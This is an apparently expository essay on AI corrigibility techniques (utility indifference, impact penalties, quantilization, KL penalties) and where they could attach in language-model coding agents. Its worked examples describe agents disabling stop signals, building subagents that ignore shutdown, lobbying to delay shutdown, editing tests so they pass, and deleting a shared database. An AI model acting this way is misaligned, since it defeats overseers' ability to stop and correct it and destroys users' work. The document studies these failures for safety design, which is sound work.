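# Where indifference corrections, impact penalties and quantilization could attach in a language-model agent

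## What a language-model agent is and where it might hold an objective

A language-model agent is a language model in a loop with an ordinary computer program. The model, a neural network that continues text, writes a command. The program executes the command and feeds the result back to the model, which writes the next one. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI are agents of this kind that write and repair software. Several different things inside such an agent could be called its goal, and they have different functions.

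The difference matters for three AI safety proposals that come from work on other kinds of agents. An indifference correction adds a term to an agent's utility so that the agent expects no loss of utility from being shut down or modified. An impact penalty lowers an action's score in proportion to how much the action changes the world. Quantilization picks an action at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution of actions, instead of picking the top-scoring action. All three assume that the agent consults a score when it acts, and it isn't obvious that a language-model agent has one.

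### How the loop runs

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex. The program around the model, which OpenAI calls a harness and others call a scaffold, assembles a prompt from instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes on file permissions and the working directory, and the user's request. Software then converts this text into tokens, integers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary, and the model produces new tokens one after another. If they spell out a tool call, such as a shell command, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. If they spell out a message to the user, the loop stops and control returns to the user. The message can be a report of finished work or a question.

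In the documentation for its agent software, Anthropic describes a session that starts with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". On the first turn (one call to the model, plus any tools it requests), the model asks for a test run, which shows three failures. On the second, it reads the source file and the test file. On the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, which now pass. On the fourth, it returns only text, so the loop ends.

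Copilot CLI has no hidden routine that weighs alternatives between turns. According to GitHub's *The agent loop*, each pass through the loop is exactly one call to the model, with "no hidden calls for planning, evaluation, or completion checking", and the scaffold's own part is "purely mechanical".

The model also carries no private record of its aims from one call to the next. Bolin explains that Codex resends the conversation with every request, and each new prompt normally begins with the old one, unchanged. When the text grows too long, a condensed version replaces it. So whatever steers the next action, including any objective, must be in the model's weights, which training has fixed, in the text of the prompt, or in the scaffold's code.

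### Policy, reward, value and utility

Most of the vocabulary for that search comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn by trial and error. The definitions below follow OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, except for the last, which comes from decision theory.

- A **policy**, written $\pi$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.
- A **reward** is a number that the agent's surroundings return after a step, high for good results and low for bad ones.
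- The **return** is the total reward over a whole run. Many formulas count later rewards for less.
- The **value** $V(s)$ of a situation $s$ is the return to expect from there on if the agent keeps to its policy.
- The **action value** $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect if the agent first takes action $a$, whatever its policy would have favoured, and keeps to the policy afterwards.
- A **utility function** assigns a number to each outcome, higher for better ones, and so ranks the outcomes.

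Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, distinguishes reward from utility, which ranks outcomes. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in the can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the trash going in. It doesn't give the robot a ranking of outcomes to consult later, and on Turner's view it gives the robot no particular reason to want the button pressed. Turner limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly in response to reward, and grants that a trained system could still come to aim at reward.

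Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, show how the vocabulary fits a language-model agent. The situation is the history $h_t$: the task prompt and every output and result so far. The action $a_t$ is one complete output of the model, for instance a whole tool call. The model generates that output token by token, so its probability is a product over its $L_t$ tokens:

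$$\pi(a_t \mid h_t) = \prod_{i=1}^{L_t} \pi(a_{t,i} \mid h_t, a_{t,1}, \dots, a_{t,i-1}).$$

In their set-up, the agent receives a single reward when the run ends. If that reward is 1 for a passing test and 0 otherwise, then $V(h_t)$ is the chance that the agent ends with a passing test if it continues as usual from this point.

No part of the Codex loop adds up or maximizes a reward, although formal definitions can make reward look like a working part of the finished agent. *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025), for example, defines an agent whose environment returns a reward at every time step, computed from the state, the action and the current goal. In the Codex loop, a command returns its output. The paper allows for textual rewards, such as "Good job!", and on that reading a line reporting three failed tests would count as one. But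 the model receives that line as more text to continue from, just as it receives the contents of a file.

### A failing test and four ways to deal with it

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass. The test checks a function that computes invoice totals from database records, and the function breaks on some old records that lack a currency. The agent can repair the function, or it can ask the user what to do about the old records, which ends the run for now. It can also edit the test to accept the wrong total, or delete the database and recreate it from a template, which removes the old records and makes the test pass. The database is shared, and the user's colleagues keep work in it that exists nowhere else.

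The table gives two numbers for each option, both made up for illustration.

| Option | Chance that the test ends up passing | Probability that the model produces this action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair the function | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Ask the user | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Edit the test | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Delete and recreate the database | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The three safety techniques assume an agent that computes a utility for each option, here the chance of a passing test, and takes the option with the highest utility. (In reinforcement learning, an agent that knows the best achievable action values $Q^*$ follows the same rule and chooses $\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)$.) This agent edits the test. If a designer subtracts 0.30 from the score for editing tests, that score falls to 0.69 and the agent deletes the database instead. If the designer also subtracts 0.30 from the score for deleting the database, that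 score falls to 0.60 and the agent repairs the function. Choosing the right corrections may be hard, as the switch to deleting the database suggests, but they clearly apply to the score, before the agent compares the options.

A language model that samples its next token uses the right-hand column. Over a hundred runs, it will edit the test about five times and delete the database about once. Subtracting 0.30 from an entry in the middle column would not change these results, because the model does not use that column.

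A correction is hard to attach to the probabilities in the right-hand column. They do govern what happens, and some agents always take the most probable token, which resembles maximizing a score. But the probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is to come next, given the model's training, and the model produces them one token at a time. Suppose the command that deletes the database is three tokens long, with probabilities 0.05, 0.5 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.01. When the sampler picks the first token, there is no complete command yet, so there is no effect on the database to estimate and penalize.

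Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, calls the two designs direct and amortized optimizers. A direct optimizer responds to a new situation by assessing possible courses of action against an objective and choosing the best. An amortized optimizer applies a learned mapping from situations to responses. If reward was used, it served only to update that mapping during training.

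The main objection to drawing the line here is that a network might learn to search. Commenters on Millidge's post point out that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer requires, and that a model which writes out its reasoning reads its own tokens back in, so it could compare plans in that text. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a reply to the post, adds that a direct optimizer sounds almost exactly like a "mesa-optimizer", a learned model that chooses outputs by searching internally against its own objective. Another commenter answers that learned rules of thumb could produce the same purposeful behaviour without search. Behaviour alone won't settle which is right. The dispute matters less to someone installing a correction, who can't use an objective in the weights until someone locates it and can change it.

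### Operative and nominal objectives

An **operative objective** is a score that the running agent compares across options at some step to choose one. A **nominal objective** is something people call the agent's goal or score but that the running agent never compares across options. Options here are things the agent could do or conclude, such as commands, edits and messages, not single tokens. The chance of a passing test is an operative objective in the maximizing agent and a nominal one in the sampling agent.

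The same score can be a nominal or an operative objective of the running agent, depending on how developers use it. A commenter on Millidge's post gives the example of a reward model, a learned scorer of outputs. If developers train the language model against the reward model and then stop using the scorer, the language model produces one output per request and nothing rates it. The reward model is then a nominal objective. Developers can instead leave the language model unchanged, have it produce many outputs per request, and filter them with the reward model. This makes the reward model an operative objective, even if it gives the same outputs the same scores in both setups.

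Web-browsing agents differ in the same way. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, Shahnovsky and Dror (2026) distinguish step-by-step agents, in which any weighing of possible clicks happens implicitly inside the model, from tree-search agents, which give each page state an explicit value between 0 and 1 and explore onward from the highest. An engineer can read the tree-search agent's values and subtract from them.

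Calling an objective "nominal" means only that there is no comparison at the time of action to which an extra term could be added. A nominal objective can still be important. Training reward may have shaped every habit the model has, and rewording the prompt can completely change what the agent does. Some effective controls, on the other hand, aren't objectives of either sort. For example, Anthropic's software lets users block a tool, in which case the model receives a rejection message and typically tries something else. A rule like that could save the shared database, but it only checks one command against a prohibition and doesn't rank options.

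### Six candidate places

An attachment point is a place in the agent where someone could alter a score or a goal to change what the agent does. The six main candidates are listed here roughly in the order in which they act.

| Candidate | What reads it | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training reward | The training algorithm, which adjusts the model's weights | Before deployment |
| Value head (a network output that predicts future reward) | The training algorithm, to judge whether an action turned out better than expected | Usually before deployment only |
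| Goal in the prompt | The model, as text | At every call during a run |
| Verifier score (a rating of candidate outputs by a model or program) | The scaffold, to pick one candidate | After the model proposes, before anything executes |
| Value in lookahead search | The search procedure, to decide which branch to follow | Before the agent commits to an action |
| Success check | The scaffold, to accept the work, continue or give up | When the model stops, or at set points in the run |

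Few agents have all six. Some training methods don't use a value head. Ren and colleagues contrast methods that learn one with methods such as GRPO, which sample a group of outputs for the same task and credit each by comparing its reward with those of the rest of the group. Verifiers and lookahead search exist only if a builder adds them, and the basic loop that GitHub documents includes neither. Even the success check is sometimes just the model's own output. In the simplest kind of loop that Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes, work stops when "Claude judges it has completed the task" or needs more context from the user.

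## Indifference corrections, impact penalties and quantilization, and what each needs

Indifference corrections and impact penalties change the scores that the maximizing agent compares. Quantilization keeps the scores but replaces arg max, the rule of choosing the option with the highest score, with a weaker rule.

The failing test can illustrate all three methods. Suppose the agent now scores its options from 0 to 10 by how many failing tests each is likely to fix and how fast (these numbers are invented too). Repairing the function scores 7. Asking the user scores 4, because an answer may take a while. Editing the test scores 9. Deleting and recreating the database scores 10, because it removes every awkward record at once, so an agent that uses arg max to pick the highest-scoring option deletes the database.

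### Paying an agent for being stopped

An agent that maximizes a score usually scores lower if someone stops it halfway, so preventing the stop raises the score. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A capable AI would take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes changing the AI's utility function so that the AI doesn't count the explosion as a loss and gains nothing by seizing the detonator. The designer has to be able to edit the utility function but doesn't have to understand the rest of it.

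The construction needs a chance event $X$, such as a quantum measurement, that sets off the explosion. Take all the possible worlds that share one history up to $X$. Let $U_1$ be the average utility of those in which the explosion follows and $U_0$ the average utility of those in which it doesn't. Each world with an explosion then gets a new utility:

$$v = u - U_1 + U_0.$$

This averages to $U_1 - U_1 + U_0 = U_0$ over the explosion worlds, which is also the average over the other worlds. Changing the probability of the explosion therefore doesn't change the agent's expected utility.

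In the coding example, suppose that repairing the function is worth 7, and that there is a 30% chance the user stops the agent before it finishes, leaving it with 0. The agent could also disable the stop signal first, which takes a little effort but guarantees 6.9.

| | Repair, leave the stop signal alone | Disable the stop signal, then repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected | 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.9 | 6.9 |
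| With 7 paid on a stop | 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × (0 + 7) = 7.0 | 6.9 |

Without the correction, the agent scores 6.9 if it disables the signal and 4.9 if it doesn't. The correction raises the second score to 7.0, so disabling the signal is no longer the better option. The difference is only the 0.1 that the agent loses by disabling the signal, because the correction removes the gain from resisting and adds no reason against it. If the agent lost nothing by disabling the signal, the two options would tie.

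### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked what a utility function for an agent with a shutdown button would have to achieve. They listed five desiderata:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press.
4. It builds subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
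5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

A fixed reward for shutting down tends to give the agent an incentive to interfere with the shutdown button. The agent gains by preventing a press if the reward is too small, and by provoking one if it is too large. Soares and colleagues point out that in the second case the agent might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers press the button.

They therefore examined a payment that depends on the agent's own expectations. Let $U_N$ be the normal utility function and $U_S$ a utility function that rewards shutting down properly. The agent takes a first action $a$, learns whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. It maximizes $U_N$ if nobody has pressed and $U_S + f(a)$ if somebody has, where

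$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a].$$

After a press, the agent's expected utility is $\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a] + f(a)$. The $U_S$ terms cancel and leave $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a]$, which is also its expected utility without a press. The agent will therefore not give up any utility just to change the probability of the press. Because $f(a)$ doesn't depend on the second action, it doesn't affect what the agent does after a press, and the agent takes whichever action $U_S$ ranks highest.

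The same cancellation causes the failure that Soares and colleagues found hardest to fix. Suppose the coding agent needs a background job to clean up the old records, and can write one that either obeys or ignores the stop signal. The job that ignores the signal is slightly quicker to write, so without a press it scores 7.1 under $U_N$ instead of 7.0. With a press, that job damages the database and scores −50 under $U_S$, while the job that stops scores 0. The correction is then $7.1 - (-50) = 57.1$ for the job that ignores the signal and $7.0 - 0 = 7.0$ for the one that obeys it. After a press, the totals are 7.1 and 7.0, so the agent writes the job that ignores the signal, because the correction cancels the damage in its score. Soares and colleagues proved that this holds for any gain under $U_N$, however small, and any loss under $U_S$, however large. The agent shuts itself down on command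 but will not give up even a small gain to make its subagents do so, which violates the fourth desideratum.

A second problem comes from the formula's "no press" condition. The agent scores an action by what happens when nobody presses the button, so it can raise the score by arranging for a press in all the bad cases. In the paper's example, a coin is worth 10 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches the coin, it expects 5. It therefore first builds a small arm to press the button on tails, which raises the expected value to 10 because the button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads.

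### Calculating the correction at the right moment

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, moves the calculation to the time step at which the press has just happened. If $x$ is the state of the world at that step, the correction is

$$f(x) = V_N(x) - V_S(x).$$

$V_N(x)$ is the total reward an agent with the normal reward function would expect from $x$ onward, and $V_S(x)$ is the same quantity for an agent with the after-press reward function. The agent receives $f(x)$ once, at that step. Its expected total from $x$ is therefore $V_S(x) + V_N(x) - V_S(x) = V_N(x)$, the same as if it had carried on with the normal reward function. In the coding example, $V_N(x)$ is 7 and $V_S(x)$ is 0, so $f(x)$ is 7.

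Holtman tested the correction in a simulated car factory. Each petrol car earns the agent 2 before people press a button and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. The agent builds ten cars per step, or nine if it also lobbies people to press the button earlier or later. Without lobbying, people press it after the sixth step. Without a correction, the agent used whatever lobbying power it had to delay the press. With the correction $f(x)$, it built petrol cars for six steps and then switched to electric ones, without lobbying, at all five levels of lobbying power that Holtman shows for this comparison.

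Holtman also tried a correction calculated one step too early, from the state just before the press. This version replays the agent's last action. If that action was to build nine petrol cars while lobbying, the normal reward function gives +18 for the cars and the after-press function gives −18, so the subtraction produces an unwanted bonus of 36. The simulation discounts future rewards, so the bonus is worth more the sooner it comes. An agent with enough lobbying power lobbied to bring the press forward.

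Holtman's simulation of the original formula from Soares and colleagues failed for a different reason. The simulated agent can often predict with certainty that the button will be pressed. The formula averages over the cases in which nobody presses it, and when those cases have probability zero, the formula divides zero by zero. Armstrong had warned of this in 2010 and recommended a quantum measurement partly because the agent can't foresee its result. When Holtman set the undefined terms to zero, the agent went back to postponing the press.

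Calculating the payment far in advance is no better. Suppose a designer writes the 7 into the code beforehand, and the agent then discovers that the repair will fix more tests than expected and is worth 9. Leaving the signal alone now gives 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 7 = 8.4, and disabling it gives 8.9. If the agent instead discovers that the repair is worth only 4, carrying on gives 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.9, and provoking a stop gives 7. So the correction needs an up-to-date estimate of the agent's prospects at the moment of the stop.

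Holtman claims that the finished design meets all five desiderata in worlds that aren't actively hostile to it, but this claim depends on some extra parts and assumptions. With the correction alone, the agent won't give up a single car to protect the equipment it will need after the press, so Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 whenever $V_S(x)$ falls below a set minimum. The penalty also stops the agent from building a petrol-car line that no signal can halt. It doesn't prevent an unstoppable line that makes only petrol engines, because the after-press reward function counts only finished cars. For cases like this, Holtman assumes that advanced agents will prefer controllable subagents because the agents' own subgoals may change.

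The minus sign in front of $V_S(x)$ is a further weakness. The agent's total increases whenever something lowers its estimate of $V_S(x)$ without lowering what it actually gets after a press. Holtman describes a device that detects which reward function the agent is running and does damage only in the imagined case used to calculate $V_S(x)$. In simulation, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier press. Holtman fixes this by changing how the agent imagines that case. A LessWrong article that shares Armstrong's title, *Utility indifference*, draws a more general lesson from a related flaw: "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

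### Impact penalties

An impact penalty makes no special provision for stopping. It makes side effects expensive. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write it as

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ scores the task, $R$ measures how much the AI changes the world, and $\mu$ sets how much that matters. They want $u$ to have an upper limit, and one that is not too hard to get close to, so that a huge success can't pay for a huge impact. In the coding example the limit is 10. If deleting the database could score 50, it could outweigh almost any penalty that a designer had calibrated on ordinary repairs.

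$R$ is hard to define because every action changes the position of countless particles, and chaotic processes like the weather amplify those changes. Armstrong and Levinstein compare two forecasts, one for a world in which the AI is on and one for a world in which nobody succeeded in turning it on. To give the second world a real probability, they suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. They describe both worlds by millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and set $R$ to the largest difference that the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values. Because these are forecasts, effects that nobody could have predicted mostly don't count. For example, if the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter who then swings a close election,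 the impact counts as low.

Later proposals measure what an agent can still do after an action. Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how easily the agent could reach each possible state of the world. The penalty is the average reduction in reachability compared with a baseline, such as inaction. The agent is penalized for breaking a vase because doing so puts every state with an intact vase out of reach.

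Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed in 2019, uses a set of auxiliary goals instead of states:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{Z} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|.$$

Here $R(s,a)is the ordinary reward for the task, not an impact measure. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the action value for auxiliary goal $i$, meaning how well the agent could do at that goal if it took action $a$ now and pursued the goal from then on. $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, $Z$ is a scaling factor, and $\lambda$ is the weight, like $\mu$ above. The auxiliary goals needn't be ones anyone wants. Turner and colleagues could use randomly generated goals because an action that destroys a lot of options tends to change how well the agent could do at most of them.

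The table applies this to the coding agent, using three auxiliary goals and an overall weight of 1. Asking the user takes the place of doing nothing. The first three rows show how well the agent could do at each auxiliary goal after each option.

| | Ask the user | Repair the function | Edit the test | Delete the database |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieve a colleague's saved work | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
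| Reproduce last year's invoices | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Detect a wrong total | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty: sum of the differences from asking | 0 | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| Task score | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Task score minus penalty | 4 | 6 | 5 | −5 |

Repairing the function has the highest score, 6. It receives a penalty of 1 for making old invoices easier to reproduce, even though that is an improvement. AUP penalizes gains as well as losses so that an agent can't accumulate power without penalty, whereas relative reachability penalizes only losses.

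The agent's action depends on the weight. Below about 0.09, the agent still deletes the database. From there up to about 0.67 it edits the test, from 0.67 to 3 it repairs the function, and above 3 it always asks. A designer who doesn't know the penalties in advance can start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful, but this works only if the measure includes the harm that matters.

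There is some reason to doubt that it would, because each $Q_i$ refers to what the agent could achieve. If the agent first copied the database to a folder that only it could open, it could still retrieve a colleague's work after the deletion. The penalty would then be small, even though the colleagues had lost everything. Soares and colleagues object to penalties for deception and manipulation on these grounds, because a penalty leaves the original incentive in place and gives the agent a reason to look for effects that the penalty's definition misses. They compare adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. The objection has less force against an agent that can't search very hard, and AUP at least doesn't require a list of forbidden effects, but the objection applies to any impact measure that an agent optimizes against.

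### Quantilization

Quantilization limits how hard the agent optimizes. Jessica Taylor's proposal, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes, needs a distribution over actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a human is to take it. The agent sorts the actions by expected utility and draws at random from the top fraction $q$ of that distribution, so $q = 0.1$ means the top 10%.

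Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives an exact version. Call the base distribution $D$ and go down the list of actions from the highest score, adding up their base probabilities until the sum reaches $q$. The action at which this happens is the threshold action. The quantilizer's probabilities are

$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ ranks above the threshold action,} \\ \text{whatever probability remains} & \text{if } a \text{ is the threshold action,} \\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ ranks below it.} \end{cases}$$

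A quantilizer with $q = 1$ samples from the base distribution. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over the actions in that distribution.

The safety guarantee follows in two steps. First, no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. This is plain for actions above and below the threshold. The threshold action fills up what is left of the fraction $q$, and it uses at most its whole base probability to do so, so its share is also at most $D(a)/q$. Second, let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm that action $a$ does. Then

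$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution, which is ten times for $q = 0.1$ and a hundred times for $q = 0.01$. The proof assumes only that the harm $c$ is never negative, so nobody has to know what the harm is or write it down, whereas an impact penalty has to measure it somehow.

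For the coding agent, let the base distribution be how often careful programmers have taken each action in similar situations, and let $q = 0.2$.

| Option, from the highest score | Score | Base probability | Part inside the top 0.2 | Quantilizer's probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the database | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Edit the test | 9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Repair the function | 7 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
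| Ask the user | 4 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The quantilizer deletes the database 5% of the time, while a maximizer does so every time. This is five times as often as the programmers do, which is the most the bound allows. Lowering $q$ to 0.01 would make the quantilizer delete the database every time too. The quantilizer is useful only if $q$ is well above the base probability of high-scoring disasters.

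The quantilizer may not improve on the programmers. Suppose deletion does 100 points of harm that the score leaves out, and the other options do none. The quantilizer's average score is 8.05 and its average harm is 5, for a net of 3.05. Sampling directly from the base distribution gives an average score of 6.31 and an average harm of 1, for a net of 5.31, while a maximizer nets −90. The best $q$ here is 0.7, which nets 5.87 and differs from the programmers' behaviour only in that the agent never asks.

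Carey's experiments had similar results. He set up three games in which the agent's score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward, and agents trained to maximize the score leaned over and fell. In all three games, quantilizers did better by the designer's standard than the maximizing agents. Compared with a network that imitated all of the human demonstrations, they did substantially better in the hopping game at $q = 0.01$ and somewhat worse in the other two games.

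Carey also shows that the guarantee covers a score that leaves out harms, provided that the demonstrators mostly avoid those harms. *When to use quantilization* explains that this assumption is reasonable because a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but shouldn't forget the ones they often commit themselves. If the score leaves out benefits instead, either plain imitation or plain maximization has a better guarantee than quantilization.

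Repeated decisions are a bigger problem for an agent that works in a loop. If the coding agent faced the same choice twenty times in a run and quantilized each time, it would have a 64% chance of deleting the database at least once, compared with 18% for the programmers. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to decision problems with many steps and, for problems with a finite number of states, gives an algorithm that finds the right policy in a reasonable amount of time. Alternatively, the agent could treat a whole run as a single action, as Carey does with whole strategies for a game. The factor $1/q$ then applies only once, but the agent needs a trusted distribution over entire runs and a score for each run before it starts.

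### Four questions for any attachment point

The three rules have a lot in common. Let $p_a$ be the chance of a stop after action $a$, let $V_N$ and $V_S$ be the expected values for that action, and let $f$ be its correction.

| Technique | How the agent chooses | What it needs besides a score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indifference correction | The action with the highest $(1-p_a)\,V_N + p_a\,(V_S + f)$ | The agent's expected value with and without a stop, at the moment of the stop |
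| Impact penalty | The action with the highest $u(a) - \mu R(a)$ | A baseline, and predictions of what follows from the baseline and from each action |
| Quantilization | A random draw from the top fraction $q$ of $D$, sorted by $u(a)$ | A trusted distribution of actions |

All three rules need an operative objective, and each also needs other inputs. These requirements lead to four questions about any place in a language-model agent where a rule could attach.

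1. Does the running agent read the score when it chooses actions?
2. Does it compare options on the score before carrying one of them out?
3. Does it have the extra inputs that the technique needs?
4. How much of its behaviour passes through that comparison?

If the answer to the first question is no, the technique can only work through training. Carey, for example, built quantilizers by ranking the demonstrations by score, keeping the best ones and training networks to imitate them. The networks received no score while playing. This approach can still produce good behaviour, but the $1/q$ bound applies to the ideal distribution, which the networks only approximate.

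The second question rules out scores that arrive too late. If the scaffold runs the tests after the agent has deleted the database, the agent gets a perfect 10, and subtracting a 15-point penalty doesn't restore the database. The question also rules out quantilization wherever the agent produces only one candidate, since there are no others to rank it against. A program that scores one proposed command and blocks it if the score is too low is a borderline case. It compares the command with doing nothing, so an impact penalty could change the decision.

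The extra inputs each technique needs often determine which of the three fits. A scorer that rates code quality contains no forecast of whether the user will stop the agent, so it gives the agent no reason to resist a stop, and an indifference correction isn't needed. Even with a forecast, someone has to define what stopping well means, for instance when the agent is halfway through changing a shared database. An impact penalty needs a prediction of what a command will do before the command runs, and the basic loop doesn't produce one. Quantilization needs a distribution over actions, which a language model already provides through its output probabilities. That distribution may not be trustworthy, though, since the model in the earlier example edits the test one time in twenty.

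An impact penalty or quantilization can apply to some of an agent's actions and not others. For example, an agent might run thirty commands while investigating a bug and then write three patches, from which the scaffold picks the one with the highest score. A designer could change which patch the scaffold picks by subtracting an impact penalty from the scores or by quantilizing over the patches, but neither would affect the commands. If each command has a 0.1% chance of deleting the database, the run has about a 3% chance of losing it before there is a patch to score.

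## Reward models and graders used in training

Most language-model agents, like the networks that Carey trained, run without a reward. Their developers use one during training but release the model's weights without it. A correction to that reward can change what the model learns, but it can't be applied later, when the agent is about to delete a database, for example.

### One training step

Developers get the reward from one of three sources, according to Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. They can run a program, for example one that executes unit tests or compares an answer with a known solution. They can prompt another language model to judge the output. Or they can train a reward model on pairs of outputs in which a person or an AI has marked the better one. A reward model typically uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference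 in scores into the probability that a judge prefers output $x$ to output $y$:

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}.$$

A lead of 2 points means an 88% chance. The formula puts no upper limit on a score.

Suppose the developers have already trained the coding agent to imitate careful programmers, and its probabilities match the base distribution in the quantilization example. They give it the failing test four times, with a fresh copy of the code and the database each time. In two runs the agent repairs the function and scores 7 each time, in one it asks and scores 4, and in one it edits the test and scores 9.

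The average score is 6.75. A method like GRPO credits each run with its distance from the average, which gives 0.25 to each repair, −2.75 to the question and 2.25 to the edited test. The training algorithm then changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{4} (r_i - \bar r)\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(\tau_i),$$

where $\tau_i$ is a run, $r_i$ its score, $\bar r$ the average and $\eta$ a step size. The gradient is the direction in which the weights have to move to make that run more likely. In a toy model with one adjustable number per option and a step size of 0.1, this single step raises the probability of editing the test from 9% to 11.5% and lowers that of asking from 30% to 23.2%. The probability of deletion hardly changes, because no run tried it.

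After many such steps, the developers release the weights. No program in the running agent computes a value of 9 for editing the test, unless the developers keep the reward model as a verifier.

An impact penalty is easier to apply in this training step than in the running agent, because the developers can measure the damage instead of predicting it. They can let the agent delete its training copy of the database, count what is missing, subtract 15 points and restore the copy.

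But the algorithm only learns from what the agent does in the sampled runs. If the agent deletes the database in 1% of runs and the developers sample eight runs per task, only about 8% of the groups of eight contain a deletion to penalize. Most harms a thousand times rarer will never appear. After training, the penalty can't respond to a kind of damage that the copied databases didn't allow.

### A KL penalty compared with quantilization

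Quantilization has a close relative in training. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, so that the policy $\pi$ maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(a)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they separate, and $\beta$ sets its price. The best policy multiplies each base probability by an exponential of the reward and rescales:

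$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \pi_0(b)\, e^{r(b)/\beta}.$$

We can check this by solving the formula for $r(a)$ and substituting it into the objective, which becomes $J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$.

The table applies the formula to the coding agent with $\beta = 2$. The last two columns use modified scores. In one, a bug in the grader gives deletion 20 points instead of 10. In the other, the developers subtract the earlier example's impact penalties.

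| Option | Base | Quantilizer, $q = 0.2$ | KL optimum | KL optimum, deletion scored 20 | KL optimum with impact penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the database | 1% | 5% | 4.7% | 87.9% | 0.005% |
| Edit the test | 9% | 45% | 25.6% | 3.2% | 7.1% |
| Repair the function | 60% | 50% | 62.7% | 7.9% | 78.4% |
| Ask the user | 30% | 0% | 7.0% | 0.9% | 14.4% |

With the original scores, the KL penalty and the quantilizer allow almost the same rate of deletion, but the bug affects them very differently. The quantilizer uses only the order of the scores, and deletion already had the top score, so it still deletes the database 5% of the time. The KL-trained policy uses the size of the scores, multiplying each action's base probability by $e^{r(a)/\beta}/Z$. If all scores lie between 0 and 10, this factor is at most $e^{10/2} \approx 148$, a much weaker limit than the quantilizer's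 factor of 5. Without a maximum score, it has no guaranteed limit.

The weakness comes from how small the penalty is for rare actions. A policy that always takes an action with base probability $p$ receives a penalty of $\beta \ln(1/p)$. This is 9.2 points for deletion and only 27.6 for an action that the base model takes once in a million tries.

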